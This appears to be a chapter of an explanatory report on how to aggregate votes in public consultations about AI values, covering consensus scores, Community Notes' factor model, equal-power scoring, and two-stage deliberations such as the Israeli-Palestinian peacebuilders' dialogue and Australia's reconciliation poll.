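Here $N(g,s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on the statement, and $N_{\text{agree}}(g,s)$ is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when there are few votes. If only three members of a group vote on a statement and all agree, their estimated support is 4/5 instead of 1. The correction has little effect in large groups, and without it the three products are 0.11, 0.34 and 0.20.

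Unlike max-min agreement, the product also increases with support above the minimum. A statement with 65% support in all three groups and one with 65%, 95% and 95% have the same minimum, but their products are 0.27 and 0.59. A "Pass" raises $N$ without raising $N_{\text{agree}}$, so it lowers the score as much as a "Disagree". A majority with no opinion on a statement about a minority's concern can therefore block the statement by passing.

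### Removing the main line of division

These two group scores require somebody, or some program, to sort people into groups first. The factor model behind Community Notes does not. Community Notes is the feature of the social network X in which users write notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name, predict the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$ as

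$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The term $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient the rater is. The rater's position on a line that the program infers from who rates alike is $f_u$, and $f_n$ is how strongly the note appeals to one end of that line. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. X publishes a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

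Suppose every rater is at either +1 or −1 on the line, all are equally lenient, and $\mu=0.5$. If everyone at +1 rates a note 1 and everyone at −1 rates it 0, then $f_n=0.5$ and $i_n=0$ fit the ratings perfectly, so the note earns no credit, even if 80% of the raters are at +1. If everyone rates it 1, then $f_n=0$ and $i_n=0.5$, and X publishes it.

Real ratings are messier, so the program looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

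$$\sum_{u,n}e_{un}^2+0.15\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big)+0.03\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big).$$

Here $e_{un}$ is the difference between a person's rating and the predicted rating. The other two parts penalise large values. The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on $f_n$, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to the note itself.

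The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the current penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. By this estimate, a note whose ratings would otherwise earn it 0.6 gets 0.32 after ten ratings and needs 18 to reach 0.40. This is a reasonable protection against flukes and organised campaigns, but small communities have fewer people to supply ratings. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X published 7.8% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When they held the number of ratings constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%.

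To apply the model to the three statements, suppose A is at one end of the line and B and C are together at the other. If we ignore the penalties and leave $\mu$ in the score, each statement scores halfway between its support at the two ends. Statement 1 scores about 0.64, halfway between 0.90 and 0.375. Statement 2 scores 0.68 and statement 3 scores 0.52.

Because $i_n$ is a midpoint, a statement with 100% support at one end and 60% at the other scores the same as one with 80% support at both ends. X now also rejects notes that lean too far to one side, whatever their $i_n$.

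Wojcik and colleagues compared the model with a plain vote in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful were 22% less likely to agree. Republicans also found the model's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler rules, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful. This is good evidence that the method finds corrections with broad appeal, but it doesn't show that the method works as well for values, where there is no false claim to correct.

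Before the final calculation, Wojcik and colleagues removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a filter on people who had written poor notes, this excluded about half of all raters. A consultation on values that borrows the model should leave out the first filter, because a minority that regularly disagreed with the outcome could lose its vote.

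### Giving every group equal power

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, organised a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, and didn't want the ranking of the final statements to depend on how many people each side had sent. Their solution was equal-power scoring, which calculates a score within each group and then averages over the groups. One version uses the Dowdall score, in which a first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3:

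$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_g\sum_k\frac{1}{k}\,p_k(s,g).$$

$G$ is the number of groups, and $p_k(s,g)$ is the share of group $g$ that ranks statement $s$ in place $k$. Suppose everyone in the example ranks the statements by how much their own group supports them. Statement 1 then comes first in A and last in B and C, so it scores $(1+\tfrac13+\tfrac13)/3\approx0.56$. Statement 2 scores 0.67 and statement 3 scores 0.61. If every person counted equally instead, statement 1 would have the highest score, 0.87.

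Konya and colleagues adapted instant-runoff voting in the same way, by averaging each statement's share of first-place rankings across the groups before eliminating the one with the lowest average.

In the example, giving the groups equal power makes each member of C count 16 times as much as a member of A. This weighting is easy to defend when the groups are in conflict and neither will accept being outvoted. In an ordinary consultation, organisers would need another reason for it, such as C's greater dependence on the system.

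| Rule | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | **79.5%** | 66.3% | 41.8% |
| Max-min agreement | 30% | **65%** | 35% |
| Group-informed consensus (product) | 0.11 | **0.34** | 0.20 |
| Factor model (simplified) | 0.64 | **0.68** | 0.52 |
| Equal-power Dowdall score | 0.56 | **0.67** | 0.61 |

Every rule except the pooled majority ranks statement 2 first, although only group B likes it best. Those rules differ on second place, which matters if the constitution has room for two statements.

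### Blocking a statement and adding one

Under max-min agreement, a statement can never score higher than its support in any one group. The same is true when the groups' levels of support are multiplied together, because each is at most 1. So a small group can lower a statement's score as far as it likes but can't raise it above the majority's level of support.

If everyone in C rejected statement 2, its pooled support would fall only from 66.3% to 62.5%, but its minimum would fall from 65% to zero. Its product would also fall to zero, apart from Polis's small correction. C can barely raise statement 3's scores, because 95% of its members already agree with it. If the other 5% agreed too, the product would rise from 0.20 to 0.21, and the minimum would stay at 35%, which only members of A can raise.

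C's power to block rules is also of limited help to it, because a chatbot has to behave in some way even when no rule covers the case. When the newcomers in the town hall example blocked "Keep answers short", the developer's other choices would still determine how long the chatbot's answers were. Blocking a rule helps a minority only if it prefers the resulting default to that rule.

Equal-power scoring comes closest to letting C add something, since it ranks statement 3 above statement 1 despite A's low support for statement 3. But Konya and colleagues used it only to order statements that had already passed a test of agreement across groups. Used this way, it can change how highly a minority's values rank but can't introduce a value that the majority doesn't share.

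### Why vague statements do well

In the town's original survey, "Treat every user with respect" had at least 90% support among both long-time residents and newcomers. The lowest support in either group was 40% for "Do not comment on a user's language mistakes" and 30% for "Keep answers short". A cross-group rule would therefore select the statement about respect, which gives a developer the least information.

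Konya and colleagues observe that people on different sides agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so methods that measure only agreement may favour bland statements. Each added detail gives somebody a reason to object, and cross-group rules magnify the effect. Suppose that 95% of each of three groups accept a vague statement, and that each added detail loses a tenth of the remaining supporters. Multiplying the three groups' support gives 0.86 for the vague version, 0.63 with one detail and 0.46 with two. The version with two details still has 77% support in every group, but only the vague version would have met the 0.723 cut-off for the public's constitution.

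This is a serious problem for separate meetings. In STELA and the Microsoft project on disability, participants mostly gave known values a more specific meaning, and the cross-group rules disadvantage that kind of contribution most.

Konya and colleagues suggest measuring how concrete each statement is and considering it alongside agreement. They also suggest combining ideas that fail separately. The town's residents might accept "Keep answers short, and do not comment on language mistakes" as a fair exchange, since most long-time residents want the first half and most newcomers want the second. Polis makes such packages difficult because it asks for a single idea in at most 140 characters. Everyone would also have to vote on the package, since support for each half doesn't show whether people would accept both.

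Another response is to stop looking for consensus at this stage. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* describes the Recursive Public project, led by the think tank Chatham House and vTaiwan. The project's organisers worried that too much emphasis on consensus would conceal the variety of opinions, so they had language models group statements by theme and displayed the groups in a diagram. This keeps the specific statements visible, but somebody still has to decide what the AI system should do about them.

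### How the groups are drawn

Suppose 90% of A, 90% of B and only 10% of C agree with a fourth statement. Its minimum is 10% and its product is 0.08, so C has blocked it. If the software put C's members in the same group as A and all votes stayed the same, support in the merged group would be 85% and the product would be 0.77. The statement would then pass the 0.723 cut-off despite C's opposition.

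A minority could easily disappear into a larger cluster on Polis. The software divides its map of participants into two, three, four and five clusters, and keeps the number that separates them best. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and points out that reports often present the number of groups as a discovery about the public, although the software can't report more than five. The software also starts each new clustering from the previous one, so nobody can reproduce the final groups from the exported votes alone. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes. They could also use it to check whether a minority that matters to them has been absorbed.

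The factor model doesn't require sorting people into groups, but it usually includes only one line of division. Wojcik and colleagues had tried adding a second, which reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073 in their small dataset. With 213 million ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second line clearly improved predictions. The first line separated left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that didn't divide them on the second line either, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on that line.

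Andreou and Sirivianos object that the one-line model records the remaining notes as having little appeal and loses the information that people at one end of the second line support them. They don't argue that X should have published these notes, some of which may simply have been less helpful. In a consultation on values, a statement that mattered greatly to people who distrust institutions might similarly appear to have little support.

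Organisers can instead define groups in advance by traits such as age, religion or language, but each additional group makes it harder for a statement to pass. The 0.723 cut-off required 85% support in each of two groups, and would require 90% in each of three groups or 94% in each of five.

Chance has a similar effect on max-min agreement. Suppose support for a statement is really 80% in every group, but only ten people from each group vote on it. Each group has a 12% chance of showing 60% support or less. With three groups, the chance that at least one does so is 32%, and with ten groups it is 72%. An organiser who adds groups to protect more minorities will therefore reject more statements that every group supports, unless the number of voters in each group also rises.

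Konya and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. They kept a statement if it either had high minimum support across the groups or did well under the factor model, so one low figure could not exclude it. Equal-power scoring has a different weakness, because a group gains influence when organisers divide it. In the example, splitting B into two groups would raise its members' share of the total power from a third to half.

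### Votes that nobody cast

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that most participants in a large online consultation vote on only a fraction of the statements. Software often fills in the missing votes.

Polis fills in missing votes only to draw its map. It codes agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the average of the votes cast on that statement. If everyone in the example who didn't agree with statement 1 disagreed with it, the average vote is +0.59 overall but −0.40 within C. A member of C who hasn't seen the statement therefore looks more like a member of A than they probably are. Small and colleagues drop people with fewer than seven votes and move those who voted on few statements further from the centre of the map. Moving people outward doesn't correct for the missing disagreement,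 because their direction from the centre stays the same.

Remesh, the platform that Konya and colleagues used, goes further and counts predicted votes as part of a group's support. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) analysed Remesh data in which a predicted probability of agreement above one half was counted as a "yes" and a lower one was counted as a "no". If each of 50 members of a minority had a predicted 45% chance of agreeing, this method would record no supporters, although 22 or 23 would be expected to agree. At 55% each, it would record all 50 as supporters. Small groups supply few real votes on which to base predictions, so such errors are probably more common for them, and under max-min agreement one wrong figure is enough to rule out a statement.

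Konya and colleagues ended with a vote in which every participant judged every remaining statement, so the final results didn't rely on predictions. This vote can expose false agreement, but it can't bring back statements that were eliminated earlier because of wrong predictions.

### Comparing the rules

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that cross-group rules protect only groups specified in advance. They propose the "proportional veto core", which lets any set of participants block statements in proportion to its size. A coalition that makes up a share $t$ of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share $1-t$ of the alternatives to it. If group C makes up 5% of participants, it can block one of 100 candidate statements only if every member prefers at least 96 others to it. Under max-min agreement,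 group C could block all 100.

Chooi and colleagues score a statement by its "critical epsilon", the smallest $\epsilon$ one must add to $1-t$ so that no coalition can block the statement. The ideal score is zero. In their tests, plurality voting and the Schulze method, which is based on head-to-head majorities, sometimes chose statements with a large critical epsilon. ChatGPT had generated both the statements and the imaginary voters' preferences, so we don't yet know how often this would happen with real people.

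Hafid and colleagues compared ways of choosing a short list from several hundred opinions. They used Remesh data on six questions about protest, with between 105 and 307 American participants per question, and scored each list on five measures:

- the percentage of people who approve of nothing on the list
- the same percentage calculated for each political group, taking the median
- the highest max-min agreement of any opinion on the list
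- the "coverage gap", or how far the most neglected opinion is from the nearest one on the list, measured by the share of people who vote differently on the two
- the share of the list that is redundant because it nearly duplicates other items

The first two measures can conflict, as the worked example shows. A list containing only statement 1 leaves 20.5% of all participants with nothing they approve of, compared with 33.8% for a list containing only statement 2. But the median of this share across groups is 60% for statement 1 and 30% for statement 2. Selecting for cross-group agreement can therefore leave more people unrepresented in total while spreading them more evenly across groups.

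No method performed best on every measure. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most popular opinions represented people no better, and sometimes worse, than choosing at random, because popular opinions tend to have the same supporters. Max-min agreement did better than popularity, but it usually left more people unrepresented than proportional selection, which reserves places on the list for sufficiently large groups. Max-min agreement scored highest on the third measure, but only because it maximises that measure by definition.

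Hafid and colleagues repeated the analysis on British data from 174 groups of five people, which included no predicted votes, and found a similar advantage for proportional methods over popularity. They couldn't include max-min agreement because the data didn't record political views, so the results for that method still depend on predicted votes.

Neither comparison measured what participants thought of the result. In a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, cited by Gelauff, participants from a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

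## Separate meetings followed by a joint one

None of the AI consultations described so far held separate meetings followed by a joint one. STELA and the Microsoft project on disability did not include the wider public, and the two groups that tried out the history tutor never met each other. Organisers have used both stages on other subjects, mainly peace and race relations, and the most complete example used a method that came from AI policy.

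### How the peacebuilders' dialogue worked

Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya and colleagues ran four rounds of online dialogue with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of Israeli and Palestinian civil society groups. They had developed the method in an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI and refined it in a study of AI alignment. The Hebrew and Arabic instructions for the language model still reflected this earlier work, giving empathy as an example of a value and explaining it as making "the user" feel heard and supported.

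The organisers formed three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Having only two groups, Israelis and Palestinians, would have risked marginalising Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either. Each group had its own round before all three took part in a joint one.

The order mattered because the first group to meet had no sign of good faith from the others. Israeli Jews met first because they belonged to the more powerful side, followed by Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and then Palestinian citizens of Israel. The organisers passed on what each group had agreed, hoping this would make the others more willing to talk.

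Every round followed the same steps. Participants joined a video call, then answered open questions anonymously on the platform Remesh and voted on each other's answers. The organisers used max-min agreement and the factor model to pick the answers most likely to have support across groups. GPT-4 extracted the distinct ideas from these answers and rewrote each as a short statement, keeping participants' own words where possible. Native speakers checked the statements against the original answers. Finally, all participants rated and ranked all the statements.

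The participants had little reason to trust the organisers, let alone a language model. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers therefore met three times in each round to approve the questions, the drafted statements and the calculated results. Native speakers also chose how the model would work in their language. They compared sets of statements without knowing how the model had produced them, and always preferred those written from instructions and examples in their own language. Konya and colleagues say the model did in a few hours what can take negotiators months, which made it practical to run four rounds of a few weeks each.

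The drawback of this speed was that the rounds themselves included little discussion. A typical Remesh dialogue lasts between 15 minutes and an hour and, as on Polis, participants can't reply to each other. More of the discussion took place between rounds, when a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders talked about the results and wrote the next questions.

### What the separate rounds contributed

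About 100 people took part in the three separate rounds. The organisers asked them about "red lines", meaning actions or words that would make further dialogue impossible. Each group named lines it would not cross itself and lines it would not accept the other side crossing. The next table pairs the top three demands of each of the two larger groups with the most closely related line the other group drew for itself.

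| What the group would not accept | Related line that the other side set itself |
|---|---|
| **Israeli Jews:** harming Israeli citizens | Supporting or justifying violence |
| Justifying the attack of October 7 | Supporting or justifying violence |
| Calling for the destruction of Israel | Refusing to recognise the Israeli side |
| **Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza:** calling for forced displacement | Talk about deporting Palestinians |
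| Denying the other's existence and the rights of Palestinians | Depriving Palestinians of human rights |
| Supporting the war on Gaza and regarding the army as moral | Harming Palestinian civilians |

Each side could see that its opponents had, without its prompting, already ruled out much of what it feared. But some of the pairs are only loosely matched. An Israeli who opposes harming Palestinian civilians may still support the army, so the last pair conceals a serious disagreement. Konya and colleagues warn that related lines are not equivalent. They don't publish the full lists from which they took the matches, and similar lines are easier to find in longer lists. The table doesn't cover Palestinian citizens of Israel, even though the organisers had rejected a two-sided design for their sake.

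The most useful result of this phase was a distinction between justifying and explaining the attack of October 7, 2023, in which Hamas and other armed groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Israeli Jews had said that nobody should justify the attack (the second line in the table). When the facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this at the end of the first round, there were immediate objections that the joint dialogue would be unfair if people could not discuss why the attack had happened. The reviewers then decided that people could explain the attack, by analysing its causes, but still could not justify it, by claiming that it was morally right. People continued to use this distinction throughout the process to introduce difficult subjects.

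Here a known value became more specific. The Israeli Jews made the demand in their separate round, but the distinction came from a small group of Israelis and Palestinians. The Israeli Jews might not have stated the demand so plainly if they had never met separately. But if it had gone straight to a vote, Palestinians might well have rejected it because they understood it as a ban on explanation. The example therefore supports having someone from the other side read a group's results early, while there is still time to ask what a statement means.

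The organisers also asked about values and visions of the future. After the three separate rounds, they compared the answers and found three shared values (peace, equality and human life) and three shared visions (independence, safety and prosperity). These headings are so general that almost any three groups might have agreed on them. The procedure encouraged this generality. Under the model's instructions, a value was a quality that behaviour can express, and no specific behaviour counted as one, so answers had to be abstract to qualify.

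Grouping the answers under common headings removed more of their content. Under "equality", for example, the Israeli Jews had written that everyone should have equal rights regardless of origin or nationality. Both Palestinian groups had also mentioned justice, and Palestinian citizens of Israel had added liberation, but the heading included neither word. Under "prosperity", the Israeli Jews' vision included respect for nature and the climate, while Palestinian citizens of Israel asked for better job opportunities. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the headings capture only an "abstract common thread". That may have been enough to build trust, but the words that the headings left out are the best place to start looking for values that a population sample would miss.

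Another reason for caution about the shared values is that later groups could learn what earlier ones had agreed, so their answers were not fully independent. If the second group named peace after hearing that the first had, its choice would be a welcome gesture but weaker evidence that both would have named peace anyway.

### The joint round

Around 120 people took part in the joint round, in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. The organisers told them that their answers would be machine-translated live and asked them to write simply. Konya and colleagues report the results for two topics, chosen for their usefulness to the Alliance. One was what to demand of world leaders, because the Alliance speaks to governments and the media abroad. The other was what to tell residents, because its members also work with the public in the region.

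The participants agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group. All sides ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. The other four were for an international fund to prepare a lasting solution, a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza, a place for civil society in peace talks, and recognition of both sides' trauma. The Alliance put all five into a joint letter.

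The five messages to residents are more revealing, because how much people agreed with a message did not match how important they considered it. The last column gives the equal-power Dowdall score, which is higher when people rank a statement near the top.

| Message to residents | Lowest support in any group | Priority score |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 |
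| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 92% | 0.49 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 0.47 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 0.43 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 |

The message about occupation had the lowest support but scored almost as high on priority as the two above it. If the organisers had required 90% support in every group, they would have dropped it and kept the one about the regional coalition, which hardly anyone considered urgent. Organisers of a consultation on AI could easily drop a minority's most important value in the same way if they record only who agrees with it and not how much it matters to them.

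The message about occupation is also fairly specific, which suggests that a cross-group stage need not end in platitudes. The model's instructions may have helped. For the joint round, they required it to be concise but not vague, and no longer required it to leave out specific behaviour. It probably helped more that all the participants were committed to peacebuilding before the project began. A cross-section of Israelis and Palestinians would be very unlikely to produce 84% support for this message on every side. Konya and colleagues stress that the findings don't represent either population.

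It is harder to say how much the separate rounds contributed to the joint result. The joint statements came from new questions that participants answered together, so the separate groups had not written the options. Konya and colleagues think the earlier rounds restored some trust and made a productive joint dialogue possible when many peacebuilders doubted that one could succeed. This is plausible, but nobody ran a joint round without the separate ones for comparison. The organisers were trying to help during a war and had little opportunity for experiments.

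The organisers also published selectively. They released only the findings from the separate rounds that had helped the joint one, and only the statements from the joint round that were meant for outsiders. They withheld each side's figures, so readers can't tell which group the 84% for the message about occupation came from, or how many people were in that group. If it had 20 members, a single vote would move its figure by 5 points. The organisers had good reasons to withhold the figures, since somebody could have used them to inflame the conflict. But they would also have withheld any value that only one group held or that failed in the joint vote. The dialogue is therefore good evidence that the two stages can work together in very difficult conditions, but it provides almost no evidence on whether separate meetings find values that a joint one would miss.

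### Regional meetings before a national poll

The Australian deliberative poll on reconciliation, held in Canberra from February 16 to 18, 2001, had the comparison that the peacebuilders lacked, though for a different part of the process. According to Abdullah and colleagues, Indigenous people first met in several regions to inform the policy proposals that the national meeting would consider. In the account on Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, advisers instead visited remote Indigenous communities to learn which issues and policies mattered to them, and prepared briefing materials over six months. This was within-group deliberation if people discussed the issues among themselves, but closer to a series of interviews if advisers mainly asked questions and took notes. In both accounts, the communities influenced the agenda of the national meeting but didn't send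 it a list of statements to vote on.

The national meeting had 344 non-Indigenous and 46 Indigenous participants. Indigenous Australians made up about 12% of the total, nearly five times their share of the population.

*Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts* (Kim, Fishkin and Luskin, 2018) analysed the answers of 339 non-Indigenous participants. The organisers had randomly assigned them to small groups with Indigenous members (185 people) or without (about 155). Participedia reports ten groups with Indigenous members and fifteen without, each with 15 people, but these group counts match the figures above only if they are swapped. Fifteen groups with Indigenous members would have had about three Indigenous members each, so few Indigenous participants would have been the only one in their group.

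Everyone answered the same questions before and after the weekend. Average support for formally acknowledging past wrongs, including an apology, rose from 57 to 72 on a scale from 0 to 100. After adjusting for initial views, the researchers found that people who had talked with Indigenous members in their group ended about 8 points higher than those who had not. This implies a rise of roughly 11 points without Indigenous members and 19 with them. Talking with Indigenous members made no clear difference to support for government assistance or for more teaching about Aboriginal history and culture, though support for the teaching had started at 83 and could not rise much further.

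Kim, Fishkin and Luskin also looked for an explanation. Participants who had Indigenous members in their group came to see Aboriginal people as more disadvantaged, by about 7 points, and those who saw more disadvantage supported all three policies more. But people who correctly answered three questions about Aboriginal history were no more supportive than those who got them wrong. The researchers measured perceptions and support in the same final survey, so they can't be sure which came first. Even so, the finding fits the organisers' impression, reported on Participedia, that first-hand stories of disadvantage had changed people's minds.

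A deliberative poll in Bulgaria in 2007 had a similar result. Non-Roma participants in small groups with Roma ended about 10 points more supportive of government help with housing in Roma ghettos than those in groups without Roma. The effect seemed stronger among people whose past experiences with Roma had been bad, though this difference could be due to chance. Only 41 of the 230 participants were in groups without Roma, so the comparison is less precise than the Australian one.

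These results help to answer a worry from the Finnish immigration experiment, that the majority might be less receptive to a minority if its members are missing from mixed tables. In a two-stage design, members of the minority can talk among themselves first and still sit with everyone else later. The Australian results also suggest that sending the others a document isn't enough, since all the participants could read the briefing, but the views of those who also met Indigenous people moved further.

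The effect of the regional meetings remains untested, because every small group, with or without Indigenous members, discussed an agenda that those meetings had helped to shape. The 11-point rise in the groups without Indigenous members may therefore have come partly from the regional meetings, or entirely from the weekend of discussion and expert panels. The poll also measured only how far non-Indigenous participants moved towards policies already on the questionnaire, not what Indigenous participants valued that others had overlooked.

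Preparing separately also did not give Indigenous participants control over the joint stage. Participedia describes a heated exchange after a minister said that the government had not apologised because it did not feel personally responsible for what earlier governments had done. An Aboriginal participant asked, "Why won't the government face their demons?" The moderator silenced him for speaking out of turn. That rule is reasonable in a hall with hundreds of people, but here it stopped one of the few people with direct experience of the subject.

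### Going back to the separate group

Both of these processes ended with the joint stage. *Facing Racism in a Diverse Nation*, a programme of local dialogues by the American organisation Everyday Democracy, lets people return to their separate groups afterwards. Abdullah and colleagues describe the full sequence as two separate sessions, six mixed ones and a final separate one, each about two hours long. The separate sessions are optional, and some communities leave them out.

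In the first session, people of the same racial or ethnic background tell each other how racism has affected them and decide which concerns matter most. People of mixed background can join any group where they feel they belong, or a group for people of mixed background. The organisers suggest some concerns, and participants add others. The session includes sensible precautions against the pressure to conform. Facilitators ask where people disagree as well as where they agree, and a ground rule requires everyone to speak only for themselves.

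The second session prepares participants for the mixed ones. They discuss earlier conversations they have had about racism with people from other backgrounds, what they would need to speak freely this time, and whether they need allies. This session might have helped the woman with the teenage son in the town hall example decide whether to tell the long-time residents about her situation and how to put it.

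The six mixed sessions move from personal stories to evidence about inequality, its possible causes and what the community could do. Then the separate groups meet again. Each compares its original concerns with the priorities from the mixed sessions, discusses why they differ and decides whether to work on anything by itself. If a concern has disappeared, its supporters find out while they can still do something about it. Neither the peacebuilders' dialogue nor the Australian poll included a step like this.

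There is also a psychological reason for the check. Abdullah and colleagues cite experiments in which members of disadvantaged groups had friendly contact with an advantaged group. When the contact focused only on what the groups shared, the disadvantaged members underestimated the inequality between the groups and became less willing to act against it. A joint stage that searches for common ground might have the same effect. Members of a minority could leave satisfied with a list that contains little of what they wanted, and notice only when they compare the two lists.

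Abdullah and colleagues add that the separate group's decision rule should depend on the result's purpose. A secret majority vote protects members who disagree with the rest. Unanimity is harder to reach but gives the group a stronger voice, for instance when it endorses or dissents from the joint conclusions. Facing Racism uses non-binding majority votes, and people who dislike a decision can stay out of the work that follows.

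The results of this design are unknown. Abdullah and colleagues explicitly make no claim that these features worked in Facing Racism, and one of them is on the staff of Everyday Democracy and co-wrote the programme's guides. Some communities already skip the separate sessions, so a comparison would be fairly easy to arrange. Researchers could randomly assign willing communities to hold or skip the separate sessions, then see whether the mixed groups set different priorities.

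### What passes from one stage to the next

Abdullah and colleagues distinguish three ways to connect the stages. Separate groups can meet inside a larger forum, hold their own meetings and exchange proposals with a representative one, or deal directly with officials, as the broadband panel did. In each arrangement, somebody has to decide whether the people themselves, their statements, or only the agenda will pass between the stages.

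In two further cases, groups sent delegates to later meetings. In the participatory budget of Porto Alegre, a city in Brazil, residents set priorities in their neighbourhoods and choose representatives for the district and city levels, where further discussion decides which priorities are kept. The process that led to the Uluru Statement, a proposal by Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people for constitutional reform in Australia, also used written records of the earlier meetings. According to Together Yes' *Uluru Statement from the Heart*, 13 regional dialogues of three days each were held in 2016 and 2017. All participants approved a draft record of their meeting, and the groups chose people to attend a national convention. The roughly 250 delegates there compared the regional records and agreed on the reforms. The convention brought together different regions, not a minority and a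 majority. The wider Australian public voted in a referendum in 2023 and rejected the proposed advisory body, the Voice to Parliament.

| Process | What passed to the joint stage | What could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Peacebuilders' dialogue | Red lines, shared values and the questions for the next round | Wording and values particular to one group |
| Australian poll | Issues and policies for the briefing | The experiences behind them, in groups without Indigenous members |
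| Facing Racism | The participants, with their own list of concerns | Concerns that nobody repeats in the mixed sessions, until the last separate one |
| Porto Alegre budget | Delegates and local priorities | Priorities that other districts outvote |
| Uluru dialogues | Delegates and signed records | Points that the convention leaves out |

The newcomers' statement, "People should be able to get help without a relative seeing the question", shows how these options differ. If the town passes on only the agenda, the other residents might discuss privacy in general and never think of relatives. If it passes on the statement, they can vote on it but may not understand why anyone needs it. If it sends the newcomers to mixed tables without a record, the other residents will hear the statement only if someone is willing to repeat it there.

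Delegates alone are also a risk. Suppose two of the ten newcomers have the problem with relatives, and the table picks two delegates by lot. The chance that neither delegate has the problem is

$$\frac{8}{10}\times\frac{7}{9}\approx62\%.$$

The delegates could still report what they had heard, but they would have to remember it and think it important enough to defend against objections. A signed record preserves what the group said, and a delegate who has lived with the problem can answer questions about it, so it makes sense to send both.

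Organisers also have to decide when the separate groups can see each other's results. In the Uluru process, the regional groups did not see each other's records until all had finished, to avoid groupthink. The peacebuilders' organisers shared results as they went, to build trust. A consultation that wants to know whether different groups hold the same values should follow the Uluru process, because agreement is better evidence of shared values when the groups reach it independently. Building trust may be worth the weaker evidence where groups are so hostile that they might refuse to meet, but most groups that an AI developer would consult are not at war with each other.

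The joint stage could involve different people and no discussion. Because it is difficult to find a representative sample in the region, Konya and colleagues suggest holding the online dialogue with a varied group of volunteers. Interviewers would then put the finished statements to a representative sample by telephone and in person, including people in refugee camps and rural areas. An AI developer could do the same with statements from several minorities' meetings, and so learn how much support each statement has in the whole population without recruiting the sample for an afternoon of discussion. But judging by the Australian evidence, people who only read the statements would probably be less sympathetic to them than people who had met the writers.

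## What to do with values that only one group holds

In the town hall example, nine of the ten newcomers want the chatbot not to comment on a user's language mistakes, but too few long-time residents agree for the statement to pass a simple majority vote or a cross-group rule. A joint meeting might or might not change enough residents' minds. Organisers usually drop such a statement, as researchers did when they compiled the public's constitution for Anthropic. A developer could instead reserve a place on the list for the group, record its dissent, protect its interest as a right or give it its own model.

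### Reserving places on the list

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers, even if nobody accepts the whole list. Participants describe their views in their own words. With $k$ statements for $n$ people, each statement should represent about $n/k$ of them. The candidate statements include anything a language model could write, as well as what participants proposed.

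The model writes candidate statements and predicts how highly each person would rate them. In each round, the procedure looks for the statement whose lowest predicted rating within some group of $n/k$ remaining people is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the list, sets that group aside and continues with the rest.

Suppose the town wants five statements from its 100 residents, so that each stands for 20 people. Sixty residents care most about speed, 25 about accuracy and 15 about keeping their questions private from relatives, and all of them give top ratings only to statements about their own concern. The procedure gives speed three statements and accuracy one, whereas taking the five most popular statements could give speed all five. The 15 people who care about privacy and the remaining five who care about accuracy have to share the last statement, which may well be a compromise.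 If the town asks for seven statements, each stands for 14 or 15 people, and the privacy group gets one of its own.

Fish and colleagues call their standard "balanced justified representation". A list of $k$ statements for $n$ people meets it if each person can be matched to a statement, with about $n/k$ people per statement, so that no group of $n/k$ or more has a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each would rate their matched statement below that level. The researchers prove that their procedure meets this standard if the model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings correctly. Real models make mistakes, so for important decisions the researchers suggest that participants vote on the list and on each other's proposals, and that the organisers adopt the list only if none of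 those proposals reveals a valid complaint.

The matching has to be balanced, or a small group could get too much space. In a sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each opinion would satisfy all ten, but readers would think the group was evenly split.

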